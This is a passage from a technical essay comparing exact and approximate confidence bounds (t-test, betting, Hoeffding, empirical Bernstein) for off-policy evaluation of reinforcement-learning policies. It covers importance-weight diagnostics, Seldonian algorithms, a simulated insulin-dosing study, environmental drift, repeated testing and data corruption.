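Because the analyst knows the behavior policy, a computer can draw replacement actions for each recorded situation, work out their weights, and use them to calculate ε. Large weights that are possible but absent from the sample therefore still widen the bound. In the hospital example, ε exceeds 1 when the harmful action is absent from the sample, so the lower bound is 0, which is useless but safer than the bootstrap's bound of 1. The betting bound on the ordinary weighted benefits is 0.499 for the same sample, so normalizing the weights doesn't help there.

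Kuzborskij and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated problem with 10,000 observations and a moderate mismatch between the policies. In 100 repetitions, the bound never exceeded the true value. For error rates up to 10%, it was considerably tighter than three other exact bounds, though still well below the true value.

They did not test Student's t. The closest method they tested was empirical likelihood, an approximate method that reweights the data as little as possible to fit each candidate value and takes its cutoff from a large-sample limit. Its lower bounds were very close to the true value on average but varied a lot from sample to sample, and for small δ they were wrong more than a fraction δ of the time.

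This mattered when the task was to pick the best of three policies by choosing the one with the highest lower bound. On simulated data, the exact bound led to the best policy every time, with an average reward of 1.00, while empirical likelihood averaged between 0.82 and 0.88. On eight real data sets, the exact bound averaged 0.90 to 0.91 and empirical likelihood 0.21 to 0.71. An approximate bound that is usually close can still be a poor basis for choosing between policies, because choosing the highest bound favors policies whose bounds are too high.

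The bound applies only when each trajectory has one decision and exactly one action in each situation earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. The original proof handled the bias incorrectly, which the authors later corrected. Extending the bound to trajectories with many steps was still future work.

### A tighter bound for small samples

Phan and colleagues improve on Anderson's bound for samples too small for the other methods. They assume a known range. For an upper bound, the procedure runs as follows:

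1. Choose a rule that ranks all possible samples from low to high, such as the value of Anderson's bound.
2. Draw $n$ uniform random numbers, and treat them as the unknown share of the population that lies at or below each sorted value.
3. Find the largest mean compatible with those shares among all samples that rank no higher than the observed one.
4. Repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile of the results.

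The proof holds for every sample size and every distribution on the range. The new bound is never looser than Anderson's when Anderson's bound is the ranking rule, and a different rule made it substantially tighter in the paper's examples. If the values can only be 0 or 1, the new bound becomes the exact binomial bound of Clopper and Pearson. In the recoded hospital data, where values can only be 0 or 0.5005, the binomial bound gives the same upper limit on harm as betting, 0.501.

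In simulations with 10,000 samples of each size, Student's upper bound fell below the true mean more often than its stated error rate when samples were small. This happened for both a right-skewed distribution and the symmetric uniform distribution. Anderson's bound and the new bound stayed within their guaranteed error rate but were looser.

The improvement disappears for importance-weighted returns from long trajectories. The new lower bound benefits from knowing the largest possible value, but when that value is 2.5 billion, as in mountain car, the bound is practically the same as Anderson's. The new bound is most useful for short trajectories, where the policies keep the weights small.

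Phan and colleagues also mention a bound by Gaffke that is very tight in practice. When they wrote, no one had proved that its error rate stays below δ, so it could not yet count as exact in a safety case.

### Smoothing the weights

An analyst can also make the tail lighter before computing any bound. Kuzborskij and colleagues include a method that adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the denominator of the weight in a one-step problem:

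$$w^\lambda=\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)+\lambda}.$$

With smoothing, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$, the bias disappears as the sample grows, and the empirical Bernstein inequality applies with a range of $\sqrt n$ instead of the original range. Unlike collapsing, smoothing changes every weight a little, so there is no sharp cutoff to choose.

Smoothing the weights introduces bias, which is severe in the hospital example. With 1,000 trajectories, λ is 0.032, and the harmful action's weight drops from 500 to about 15. Its contribution to the expected harm falls from 0.5 to 0.015. A t-test on the smoothed harms would have a much more reliable standard error, but it would bound the mean of the smoothed harms rather than the true expected harm.

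As with collapsing, a lower bound on the smoothed mean stays valid for nonnegative returns, but an upper bound needs recoding or a separate allowance for the bias. In the simulated selection task, choosing by the smoothed bound gave average rewards of 0.71 with 5,000 observations and 0.90 with 20,000, compared with 1.00 for the self-normalized bound at both sizes.

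## Can the data show that the t-test is safe to use?

Exact bounds usually need more data than the t-test, so an analyst may want to know whether the t-test is safe for a particular data set. Statisticians have several checks for this, most of which use only the importance weights. Failing a check is good evidence against using the t-test, but passing one is weak evidence that the t-test is safe, because a sample that lacks the rare trajectories with large weights can make the two policies look almost the same.

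### Three quick calculations

The weights have a known mean of 1, so the analyst can compare their sample average with 1 and use the t-test to judge the gap. If the t-test's 95% upper bound on the mean weight is below 1, the bound is wrong. This should happen in about 5% of samples, but in the 20-step example with the 0.9 policy, it happens in nearly three quarters of samples of 1,000 weights.

The second calculation is the effective sample size,

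$$\widehat{\text{ESS}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ if all the weights are the same and is close to 1 if a single weight dwarfs the rest. It estimates $n/\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]$, which one can call the true effective sample size. Metelli and colleagues show that, for returns between 0 and 1, the variance of the importance-weighted average is at most 1 divided by this true value. A true effective sample size of 100 therefore guarantees a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

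The third is the largest weight's share of the total, $\max_i w_i/\sum_i w_i$. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proposes averaging this share over many simulated samples and treating $n$ as large enough if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01.

The table shows the results of these calculations for samples of 1,000 trajectories. In the hospital example, the behavior policy takes the harmful action once in 1,000 trajectories and the evaluation policy takes it half the time. The last column describes a typical sample from the 20-step example, in which one trajectory has 17 As and none has more.

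| | Hospital, harmful action absent | Hospital, harmful action once | 20-step example, 0.9 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight (true mean 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Estimated effective sample size | 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| True effective sample size | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.05 |
| Largest weight's share | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

All three calculations give a clear warning in the 20-step example, even though the sample contains none of the trajectories that matter most. The estimated effective sample size of 2.9 out of 1,000 is about 60 times too high, but it is still low enough to be alarming.

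In the hospital example, the t-test's upper bound on harm is wrong when the harmful action is absent, yet the effective sample size and the largest share look perfect. Once the action appears, the bound is correct, but both measures look terrible. Only the average weight indicates a problem when the action is absent.

The average weight can also fail to reveal that a harmful action is missing from the sample. Suppose the evaluation policy takes the action 1% of the time and the behavior policy takes it once in 100,000 trajectories. A sample of 1,000 trajectories almost certainly lacks it, and the average weight is then about 0.99 instead of the expected 1. Ordinary variation in the other weights would easily hide that gap, but an expected harm of 0.01 could be far above what a hospital tolerates.

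Chatterjee and Diaconis propose averaging the largest share over many simulated samples, which helps in the hospital example. The average share there is 0.26, far above the 0.01 cutoff, because most simulated samples contain the harmful action. But if the behavior policy took that action only once in a million trajectories, the average share would be about 0.002, which would pass the check. Chatterjee and Diaconis give essentially this case as a counterexample to their check.

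### The shape of the tail

A different kind of check extrapolates from the large weights in the sample to larger ones that it may lack. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, take the largest $3\sqrt n$ weights, or the largest fifth if that is fewer. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these weights exceed a cutoff $u$:

$$\Pr(w>u+y \mid w>u)=\left(1+\frac{ky}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k}.$$

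The scale is σ, and the shape $k$ measures how heavy the tail is. When $k$ is positive, it equals 1 divided by the tail index, so moments of order below $1/k$ are finite. The variance becomes infinite at $k=0.5$. For Gaussian policies with the same mean, $k$ is 1 minus the ratio of the behavior policy's variance to the evaluation policy's.

| Shape $k$ | Evaluation policy's standard deviation (behavior policy's = 1) | Consequence |
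|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Below 1.22 | Skewness is finite, so the Berry–Esseen theorem applies |
| 1/3 to 0.5 | 1.22 to 1.41 | Variance is finite, but skewness is infinite |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.41 to 1.83 | Variance is infinite, but smoothed estimates are still usable |
| Above 0.7 | Above 1.83 | Smoothed estimates are unreliable too |

Vehtari and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.7 for the estimated $k$, or $1-1/\log_{10} n$ for samples below about 2,000, which is 0.5 for a sample of 100. This threshold is for their estimator, which replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted distribution and then normalizes. It is too lenient for a t-test on the raw importance-weighted returns, because an estimate of 0.6 would pass the 0.7 threshold even though the t-statistic does not converge to a normal distribution when the true $k$ is 0.6.

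They also give a rule of thumb for the sample size their estimator needs, $10^{1/(1-k)}$. This is 100 at $k=0.5$, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 10 billion at 0.9.

The shape estimate is useful even when the weights have an upper limit, because until a sample comes close to that limit, its weights behave as if there were none. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a Student t distribution and reweighted them to a normal distribution in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights always had a finite maximum, but by 128 dimensions only a few of the 10,000 points had any practical influence, and the estimated $k$ correctly indicated this.

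The 20-step example shows why this works. Each additional A multiplies the weight by 9. The number of trajectories with at least that weight would fall by a factor of 81 with each additional A if $k$ were 0.5, and by a factor of 9 if $k$ were 1. The number actually falls by a factor of only 3.5 from 15 As to 16, and by 4.6 from 16 to 17. These weights are common enough to appear in a sample of 1,000, and this slow decline implies a $k$ well above 1.

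The hospital example has no such pattern, because the weights jump straight from 0.5 to 500. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that the tail can be made to look thin until a huge weight appears, but they report seeing this in their own applications only in very small samples. That is reassuring for the smooth distributions common in Bayesian statistics, but less so for logs from a nearly deterministic policy, where a single rare action can produce a huge weight.

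Koopman, Shephard and Creal (2009), in *Testing the assumptions behind importance sampling*, use the shape estimate to formally test whether the variance is finite, an assumption they say analysts seldom check. R-bloggers' *checking for finite variance of importance samplers* describes likelihood-ratio, Wald and score tests of whether the shape is below 1/2. In off-policy evaluation, the analyst can often tell from the policies alone whether the variance is finite. But finite variance does not rule out the skewness that makes the t-test fail in the 20-step example.

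### How much data does an accurate estimate need?

Chatterjee and Diaconis also worked out how large a sample importance sampling needs. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight when the trajectories come from the evaluation policy:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_e[\ln w].$$

The required sample size is roughly $e^D$. More precisely, with $n=e^{D+t}$ trajectories and returns between 0 and 1, the expected absolute error of the estimate is at most

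$$e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr_e\!\left(\ln w>D+\tfrac t2\right)}.$$

With $n=e^{D-t}$ trajectories, the probability that the average weight reaches even $1-\varepsilon$ is at most

$$e^{-t/2}+\frac{\Pr_e\!\left(\ln w\le D-\tfrac t2\right)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If $\ln w$ is rarely far from $D$, both expressions are small for moderate $t$. The estimate is then usually too low with fewer than $e^D$ samples and accurate with more.

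In the 20-step example with the 0.9 policy, each step contributes $0.9\ln1.8+0.1\ln0.2=0.368$, so $D$ is 7.4 and $e^D$ is about 1,600. This is also the weight of a trajectory with 18 As, the average number under the evaluation policy. The transition is gradual because $\ln w$ has a standard deviation of 2.9, and one standard deviation either side of $D$ corresponds to roughly 80 to 30,000 trajectories. About 73% of samples of 1,600 trajectories still contain none with 18 or more As.

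The exponential of the divergence can also be far too low. It is only 16 in the hospital example, because half of the evaluation policy's trajectories have a weight of 0.5 and half have a weight of 500, and the average logarithm falls between the two. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove a sharper condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. It implies that the average weight settles at 1 if and only if the weight of a trajectory drawn from the evaluation policy becomes negligible compared with $n$, so $n$ must be far above 500 in the hospital example.

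The estimated variance is a poor guide to whether the sample is large enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with a problem like the 20-step example, but with 100 steps and an evaluation policy that picks A 70% of the time. As they increased the sample to a million, the estimated standard deviation of the average stayed fairly small. They calculated the true standard deviation directly, and with a million samples it was still about 1.7, which is larger than the average's mean of 1.

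They also prove that for any tolerance there is a fixed sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, however different the two distributions are. This makes the estimated variance a flawed check of convergence, because more data is needed when the distributions differ more. The proof uses sample sizes of up to about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1, so it shows a flaw in principle, and the example is better evidence of what happens in practice.

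### Why an accurate mean need not be normal

A sample large enough for an accurate estimate can still be much too small for the t-test. The mean depends on trajectories typical of the evaluation policy, which have about 18 As. The size of the random error depends on the squared weights, which give even rarer trajectories more influence. If one draws trajectories in proportion to their contribution to the second moment, each step is an A with probability $1.8^2/(1.8^2+0.2^2)=0.988$, so a trajectory has 19.8 As on average. The sample mean is close to normal only if the sample contains many such trajectories.

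Kabluchko (2009), in *Limiting Distributions for Sums of Independent Random Products*, finds both thresholds for sums of exactly this kind, where each term is a product of $T$ independent factors. Let $\varphi(r)$ be the logarithm of the mean of a single factor raised to the power $r$. With $e^{cT}$ terms and growing $T$, the average is accurate if $c$ exceeds $c_1$ and has a normal limit if $c$ exceeds $c_2$, where

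$$c_1=\varphi'(1)-\varphi(1),\qquad c_2=2\varphi'(2)-\varphi(2).$$

Between the two thresholds, the average is close to its mean, but its remaining error is strongly skewed rather than normally distributed. For importance weights, $\varphi(1)=0$ and $c_1$ is the divergence per step. With the 0.9 policy, $c_1$ is 0.368 and $c_2$ is 0.627.

| Steps | Scale for an accurate mean, $e^{c_1T}$ | Second moment of the weight | Scale for a normal mean, $e^{c_2T}$ |
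|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 141 | 530 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 20,000 | 280,000 |
| 40 | 2.5 million | 390 million | 79 billion |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for long trajectories, and the t-test needs more trajectories than the last column lists. With 280,000 trajectories of 20 steps, the average weight still has a skewness of 1.4.

The gap is wider for log-normal weights. *Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model* (2018) gives thresholds which imply that the sample size needed for normality is the fourth power of the sample size needed for accuracy. For Gaussian policies whose means are three standard deviations apart, accuracy requires about 90 trajectories and normality about 66 million.

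If the variance is infinite, no sample size makes the sample mean approximately normal, but the divergence can still be small. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that taking logarithms reduces the influence of rare, large weights. When the evaluation policy's variance is six times the behavior policy's, $e^D$ is only 5. The average of 1,000 weights might then be close enough to 1 for a rough estimate, but the t-test still rules out the true mean in about half of samples, as in the earlier calculation.

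### Checks that use the policies instead of the outcomes

As the comparison of two nearly identical populations showed, no procedure can determine from a sample alone how heavy an unseen tail is. Off-policy data have an advantage over medical costs or trade flows because the analyst knows both policies and can calculate how large the weights could be, and often how frequently large ones occur, before seeing any outcomes.

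Metelli and colleagues estimate the weight's second moment from the policies and the situations in the log:

$$\hat d_2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s_{i,t})^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

The inner sum covers every available action, including those the behavior policy never took in the sample. In the hospital example, $\hat d_2$ is $0.5^2/0.001+0.5^2/0.999=250$, so the effective sample size for 1,000 trajectories is 4, whether or not the harmful action appears. In the 20-step example, the formula gives the exact second moment of 20,000. However, it doesn't account for situations missing from the log, which may include some that only the evaluation policy would reach.

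The analyst can also simulate the weights. Drawing actions from the evaluation policy is more efficient than drawing them from the behavior policy, because $\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]=\mathbb{E}_e[w]$ and large weights are common under the evaluation policy. In the 20-step example, 12% of trajectories drawn from the evaluation policy have the largest possible weight, compared with one in a million drawn from the behavior policy. If each trajectory has a single decision, the analyst can redraw actions for the recorded situations. Longer trajectories usually require a simulator, because each action affects what happens next.

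With simulated weights, the analyst can measure the t-test's error rate by generating many data sets of the planned size under the behavior policy and counting how often the upper bound on the mean weight is below 1. In the hospital example with 1,000 trajectories, this would give 37%, the same as the actual error rate for harm. In general the two rates differ, because harm may be concentrated in trajectories with large or small weights. The analyst can try several hypothetical patterns of harm, but only outcome data can show which is closest to the truth.

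Li tested the effective sample size as a pre-check in the benchmark of rules that treat a fixed share of a population. Across logging environments, an unreliable estimate had a lower effective sample size than a reliable one about 85% of the time. The check was much weaker at comparing candidate policies within a single log, which is the comparison a practitioner usually needs. The best cutoff also did not carry over between settings.

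The check also depended on accurate behavior probabilities. When Li estimated these probabilities with progressively worse models, the 85% fell to about 50% and then to 5%, at which point the unreliable estimates almost always looked safer than the reliable ones. The hospital example shows how this can happen. If the harmless action's probability is logged as 0.5 instead of 0.999, a sample without the harmful action has an average weight of 1 and an effective sample size of 1,000. If the harmful action's probability is also logged as 0.5, $\hat d_2$ is 1, the value for identical policies.

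## When is each bound justified for a safety decision?

No check on the data can prove that the t-test is valid, so anyone who uses it accepts an assumption that may be false. Thomas and coauthors accept it openly, giving algorithms that rely on approximate bounds a different name from those that rely on exact ones. They have often chosen the approximate kind because it needs less data. Whether needing less data justifies the risk depends on what the bound is for and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

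### Safe and semi-safe, Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy worse than a chosen baseline is at most δ. The algorithm may assume only that the environment follows fixed rules, and the guarantee must hold however the user tunes it. A semi-safe algorithm would be safe except that it also relies on a false but reasonable assumption, such as that the sample mean is normally distributed. Their algorithm is safe with the collapsed-tail bound and semi-safe with the t-test or the BCa bootstrap.

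In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea from performance to any harm that a user can measure. Let $D$ be the data, $a(D)$ the policy that the algorithm returns, and $g$ a function that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably. The algorithm is Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if

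$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

An algorithm is quasi-Seldonian if its safety guarantee holds only under reasonable but false assumptions. Both Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms may return "No Solution Found", which leaves the existing policy in place.

The t-test is exact for normal data. But according to Thomas and colleagues, designers cannot call a t-based algorithm Seldonian by listing normality as a condition of use if the real problems are unlikely to meet that condition. They also warn that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm relies on, so its designers should state them.

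### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The 2019 paper tests a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, for whom too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. A formula with two adjustable settings determines the dose before each meal, and each day is one trajectory. The behavior policy draws the settings at random each day from a range a physician might propose. The algorithm considers 27 alternatives, each of which draws them from a range covering a quarter of the original.

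Each day's score is at most 0 and decreases as blood sugar falls further below its target. The algorithm adopts an alternative policy only if a t-based lower bound on that policy's expected score is at least as high as a t-based upper bound on the existing policy's. Because it computes 28 bounds from the same data, it uses an error rate of 0.05/28, or about 0.18%, for each one.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials. The algorithm sometimes found an acceptable alternative with one month of data and always did with five. It never chose one that made low blood sugar worse, whereas a similar algorithm without the safety test often did. In these trials, the algorithm used predictions from an approximate model of the patient to reduce the variance. Without the model, it made more errors, but still in well under 5% of trials.

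Zero errors in 200 trials rules out error rates above about 1.5%. But the experiment provides almost no evidence about rare large weights, because it has none. Each alternative is four times as likely as the behavior policy to choose any setting in its smaller range, so days in that range start with a weight of 4. The algorithm drops the other days and multiplies the remaining weights by 1/4 to correct for dropping them, which makes each one exactly 1. The estimate is then an ordinary average over the days in the smaller range.

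The scores themselves can have a long left tail, because a day with severely low blood sugar scores far below the others. This makes a t-test's lower bound more likely to be too high, especially when the sample contains no such days. One month of data leaves only seven or eight days per alternative, and if severe episodes occur on one day in 20, eight days will include none 66% of the time. The strict 0.18% level probably prevented many errors, because with eight days it makes the t-test subtract about 4.3 standard errors, compared with 1.9 at the 5% level.

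### Tutorials and recent practice

The researchers' tutorials also favor the t-test. One UMass Amherst tutorial shows readers how to build a quasi-Seldonian algorithm because such algorithms tend to be more practical and need less data. The next, *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, calls the normality assumption reasonable for a sufficiently large sample but doesn't say how large. It then describes the algorithm as Seldonian, although it is quasi-Seldonian by the tutorial's own definition.

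The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial H* applies the t-test to importance-weighted returns from 1,000 trajectories on a three-by-three grid. It calls the algorithm "technically" quasi-Seldonian for this reason, but later describes the result as a high-probability guarantee. The t-test is sensible here because the new policy never makes an action more than about a third more likely than before, so the second moment of the weight grows by only 2% to 4% per step. If the policies were much further apart, the same code could still report that a policy had passed, but there would be far less reason to believe it. Returns on this grid can be negative, so large weights could also produce a long left tail.

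Approximate intervals remain common in health care research. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) combine real and synthetic patient records and use a normal approximation to compute an interval for a policy's average performance. The intervals covered the true values in their simulations, but coverage is guaranteed only as the sample size approaches infinity. They also recommend capping the largest weights at a level proportional to $\sqrt n$ when necessary, and acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for the resulting bias.

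That omission can make an upper bound on harm much less reliable. In the hospital example with 1,000 trajectories, a cap of $\sqrt{1000}$ would reduce the harmful action's weight from 500 to about 32. A t-based upper bound would then reach the true harm of 0.5 only if the action occurred at least 11 times, and it occurs once on average. The error rate would therefore rise from 37% to almost 100%.

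### The case for the t-test

The strongest practical reason to use the t-test is that, with the data available, an exact bound may never be tight enough for a good policy to be approved. In the diabetes example, the existing policy averaged −0.11 on a score that penalizes both high and low blood sugar, so its average for low blood sugar alone was at least −0.11. Since no policy can score above 0, an exact lower bound must be within 0.11 of an alternative's true average for that alternative to be approved.

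The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a later version of this experiment, stops the simulation when blood sugar falls to 36 milligrams per deciliter. If blood sugar never falls lower than that, the worst possible daily score is −3.2. At the same 0.18% level, Hoeffding's inequality would need about 28 years of daily records to come within 0.11. Any exact bound that used only this range would need at least 21 months of records to approve an alternative more than half the time. The t-test needed between one and five months.

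The t-test needs less data because it assumes the recorded days are representative of the missing ones. A physician may have good reason to believe this, for example because the patient's glucose monitor sounds an alarm long before a severe episode. But the same reason would also justify assuming a narrower range of returns, which would tighten the exact bounds too.

Thomas and colleagues also point out that the t-test and the bootstrap are standard in high-risk medical research. But clinical trials usually assign each treatment to a large share of the patients, so no patient in such a trial has a weight of 500.

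### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Refusing a better treatment harms patients too, and a bound that controls only wrong approvals ignores this cost. Let $q$ be the share of candidate policies that are better than the current one. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the test approves a worse policy and $P$ the probability that it approves a better one. If a wrong approval costs $C_A$ and a wrong refusal costs $C_R$, the expected cost per candidate is

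$$(1-q)\,\alpha\,C_A + q\,(1-P)\,C_R.$$

Suppose half the candidate policies are better and half are worse. An exact bound approves 20% of the better ones and almost none of the worse ones, while a t-bound approves 60% of the better ones and 5% of the worse ones. The t-bound then has the lower expected loss as long as a wrong approval does less than eight times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Many decisions about advertising or recommendations easily meet that condition.

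The answer changes greatly if the t-test's error rate is not near 5%. In the harmful-action example, where the error rate is 37%, the t-bound has the lower expected loss only if a wrong approval is less than 1.1 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The answer also changes if good candidates are rare. If only one candidate in ten is better, the limit is 0.9 even with an error rate of 5%.

The harm from a wrong refusal depends on what happens next. If the hospital can keep its current treatment and collect more data, patients miss only the improvement they would have had in the meantime. The harm can be much greater if the current treatment is failing. Thomas and colleagues note that some applications have no acceptable default, so "No Solution Found" is not a usable answer.

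### A changing environment

Every bound computed from old data also assumes that the environment will behave as it did before. Thomas and colleagues argue that if the environment is changing, the error from assuming normality may be minor compared with the error from assuming no change. An analyst who accepts the larger error would then gain little from an exact bound.

Sampling error and a fall in the policy's expected return after data collection add up. Suppose the data are normal, the standard error is 0.02, and the new policy's expected return falls by 0.02 between data collection and deployment. The 95% t-bound is then too high 26% of the time instead of 5%. A bound that subtracts 2.72 standard errors, as empirical Bernstein does in large samples, is too high 4% of the time, because its extra margin happens to cover the fall.

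That protection is accidental and disappears with more data. With ten times as many trajectories, the standard error shrinks to 0.0063 while the fall stays at 0.02. The t-bound is then wrong 94% of the time and the looser bound 67%. Neither bound can correct for this, because the data were collected before the environment changed.

The valid way to account for a change in the environment is to subtract a separate allowance. If the expected return cannot fall by more than $d$, subtracting $d$ from an exact lower bound gives another exact lower bound. Subtracting $d$ from a t-bound does not correct the error from assuming normality, which is large in the harmful-action example even though the environment does not change.

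The allowance is hard to determine, though. Chandak and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on how fast a policy's expected return can change. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, each step's reward counts 5% less than the previous one's, and the transition probabilities out of any situation can shift by a total of 0.001 per episode. The expected return could then change by up to 0.38 per episode. Possible returns span a range of 40, so an allowance based on this limit would cover the whole range after about 100 episodes.

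They therefore assume that performance follows a smooth trend and forecast it. In their simulated recommender system, they compared this method with one that ignored change and one without a safety test. The target error rate was 5%.

| Speed of change | Worse policy deployed, no safety test | Safety test that ignores change | Safety test on forecast performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
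| 1 | 37.6% | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 38.6% | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Ignoring drift did the most harm when the drift was slow. Chandak and colleagues explain that faster drift makes the estimates noisier, which widens the intervals and stops the algorithm from replacing the existing policy. Slow drift leaves the intervals narrow even as the old data become misleading, so an analyst can't safely ignore drift just because it is gradual.

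These results support the premise that drift can push an error rate far above δ. Modeling the drift fixed the problem, whereas a looser test for a fixed environment would still have ignored the drift. In the fixed environment, however, the forecast improved on the existing policy by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.85 for the test that assumed no change. The forecast can also fail if performance jumps suddenly, for example after a hospital changes its equipment.

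### Stricter error rates

A team deciding about a dangerous system may want δ = 0.001 instead of 0.05. The t-test's error rate is then further from δ in relative terms, because skewness distorts the far tail of the t-statistic most. The table applies the earlier skewness formula to the mildly skewed gamma distribution (γ = 1.41) with 2,000 observations. The last column shows how much more data a betting bound needs for the same width, ignoring the effect of the range.

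| δ | Excess error of the t upper bound, as a share of δ | Data for a betting bound, relative to the t-bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 2.2 times |
| 0.01 | 17% | 1.7 times |
| 0.001 | 36% | 1.4 times |
| 0.0001 | 60% | 1.3 times |

As δ gets smaller, the t-test becomes less reliable and the exact bound needs less extra data relative to the t-test. Keeping the t-test's excess error within 20% of δ takes about $121\gamma^2$ observations at δ = 0.05 but about $3{,}200\gamma^2$ at δ = 0.001, or 26 times as many.

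When the decisive trajectories are missing from the sample, as in the harmful-action example, a stricter δ doesn't help the t-test. Only more data does, and reducing the probability that the harmful action is absent to 0.1% takes about 6,900 trajectories.

### Searching for a policy

A bound's error rate applies to a policy chosen without looking at the test data. Searching for a policy using that data violates this condition and is particularly harmful because it favors policies whose faults happen not to appear in the sample.

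Suppose a hospital compares 20 policies. Each policy often takes a different harmful action, which the behavior policy takes only once in 1,000 trajectories. In a sample of 1,000 trajectories, each action has a 37% chance of being absent, so at least one of the 20 is almost certain to be absent. If the hospital picks the policy with the lowest estimated harm, it will pick one whose harmful action is absent from the sample, because that policy's estimated harm is 0.

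The Seldonian Toolkit example had a similar problem. When its designers let the algorithm shrink the range of insulin settings by any amount, it chose ranges so small that they contained only a few days of data. Penalizing small ranges did not fully solve this, so the designers required every range to be a third the size of the original.

The standard protection is to choose the policy with one part of the data and test it once on the rest. UMass Amherst also doubles the width of the interval during the search, because the search tends to overestimate the chance that its choice will pass. The doubling affects only how often a policy passes, since the final test uses the normal width.

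A held-out test removes the error that the search adds, but not the error of the bound itself. In the example with 20 policies, a new sample of 1,000 trajectories has a 37% chance of not including the chosen policy's harmful action, and when it doesn't, the t-test's upper bound on harm is again 0. An exact bound on the recoded scores would be wrong at most 5% of the time.

If there are only a few candidates, the analyst can instead test them all on the same data and divide δ among them, as in the diabetes study. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, each test gets 0.0025, and Hoeffding's inequality needs twice as much data as for a single candidate. Dividing δ also moves each t-test further into the tail, where its approximation is worse.

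### Testing repeatedly

Even a perfectly calibrated test produces more errors the more often a team uses it. If a hospital tests a new bad policy each month with fresh data and a 5% error rate, the chance of approving at least one within a year is 46%. In general, the error rate over $k$ tests is at most $k\delta$. (Thomas and colleagues print $2\delta$ for $k$ rounds, apparently a misprint.)

A hospital that wants a total error rate of 5% over 12 tests can use δ = 0.0042 for each. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 1.8 times as much data per test as it would at δ = 0.05. If the hospital wants to monitor one fixed policy as data arrive, a confidence sequence allows it to check the results any number of times.

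Because fresh data are expensive, Chandak and colleagues reuse old test data in later rounds, as Thomas and coauthors did on mountain car. Chandak's group considers the error this adds negligible compared with the error from ignoring drift. That is plausible for their simulations, but a safety case should not describe a result based on reused test data as exact.

### Corrupted records

All the bounds assume that the records are genuine. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) studies an attacker who changes the training data in the most damaging way possible. It shows that some Seldonian methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records and proposes a more robust algorithm.

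Importance weighting makes this kind of attack easy because one false record can have a very large weight. Suppose an attacker takes 1,000 importance-weighted returns that are all zero and replaces some of them with the largest possible value. By the earlier calculations, three false records are enough to raise the t-test's lower bound above zero, compared with about 22 for empirical Bernstein and 39 for Hoeffding. The two exact bounds are harder to manipulate here only because they are wider, and their guarantees do not cover false data.

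### Choosing a bound

The table below assumes genuine records, correct behavior probabilities, and a policy chosen without using the test data. It also assumes that the environment is stable or that the analyst has allowed for change separately. If these conditions fail, none of the bounds justifies deployment. Returns and harms lie between 0 and 1 before weighting. The skewness γ should come from the two policies or a simulator, because it may not show up in a sample.

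| Quantity bounded | Long tail of the weighted values | Range | δ and sample size | Costlier mistake | Defensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, from below | Right | Huge or unknown | Any δ, enough data for a useful exact bound | Wrong approval | Betting or collapsed-tail bound |
| Benefit, from below | Right | Huge or unknown | δ near 0.05, too little data for a useful exact bound | Wrong refusal | t-bound, labeled approximate, as grounds for a small trial |
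| Benefit, from below | Left | Known | Any δ, small or moderate sample | Wrong approval | Betting bound |
| Harm, from above | Right | Huge or unknown | Any | Wrong approval | Score 1 − harm before weighting, then an exact lower bound |
| Harm, from above | Right | Known and small | Any δ, sample much larger than the range divided by the tolerated harm | Wrong approval | Betting or empirical Bernstein bound |
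| Either | Slight, on either side | Known and small | δ = 0.05, more than $121\gamma^2$ trajectories | Wrong refusal | t-bound |
| Either | Slight, on either side | Known and small | δ of 0.001 or less, or many tests | Wrong approval | Betting bound |
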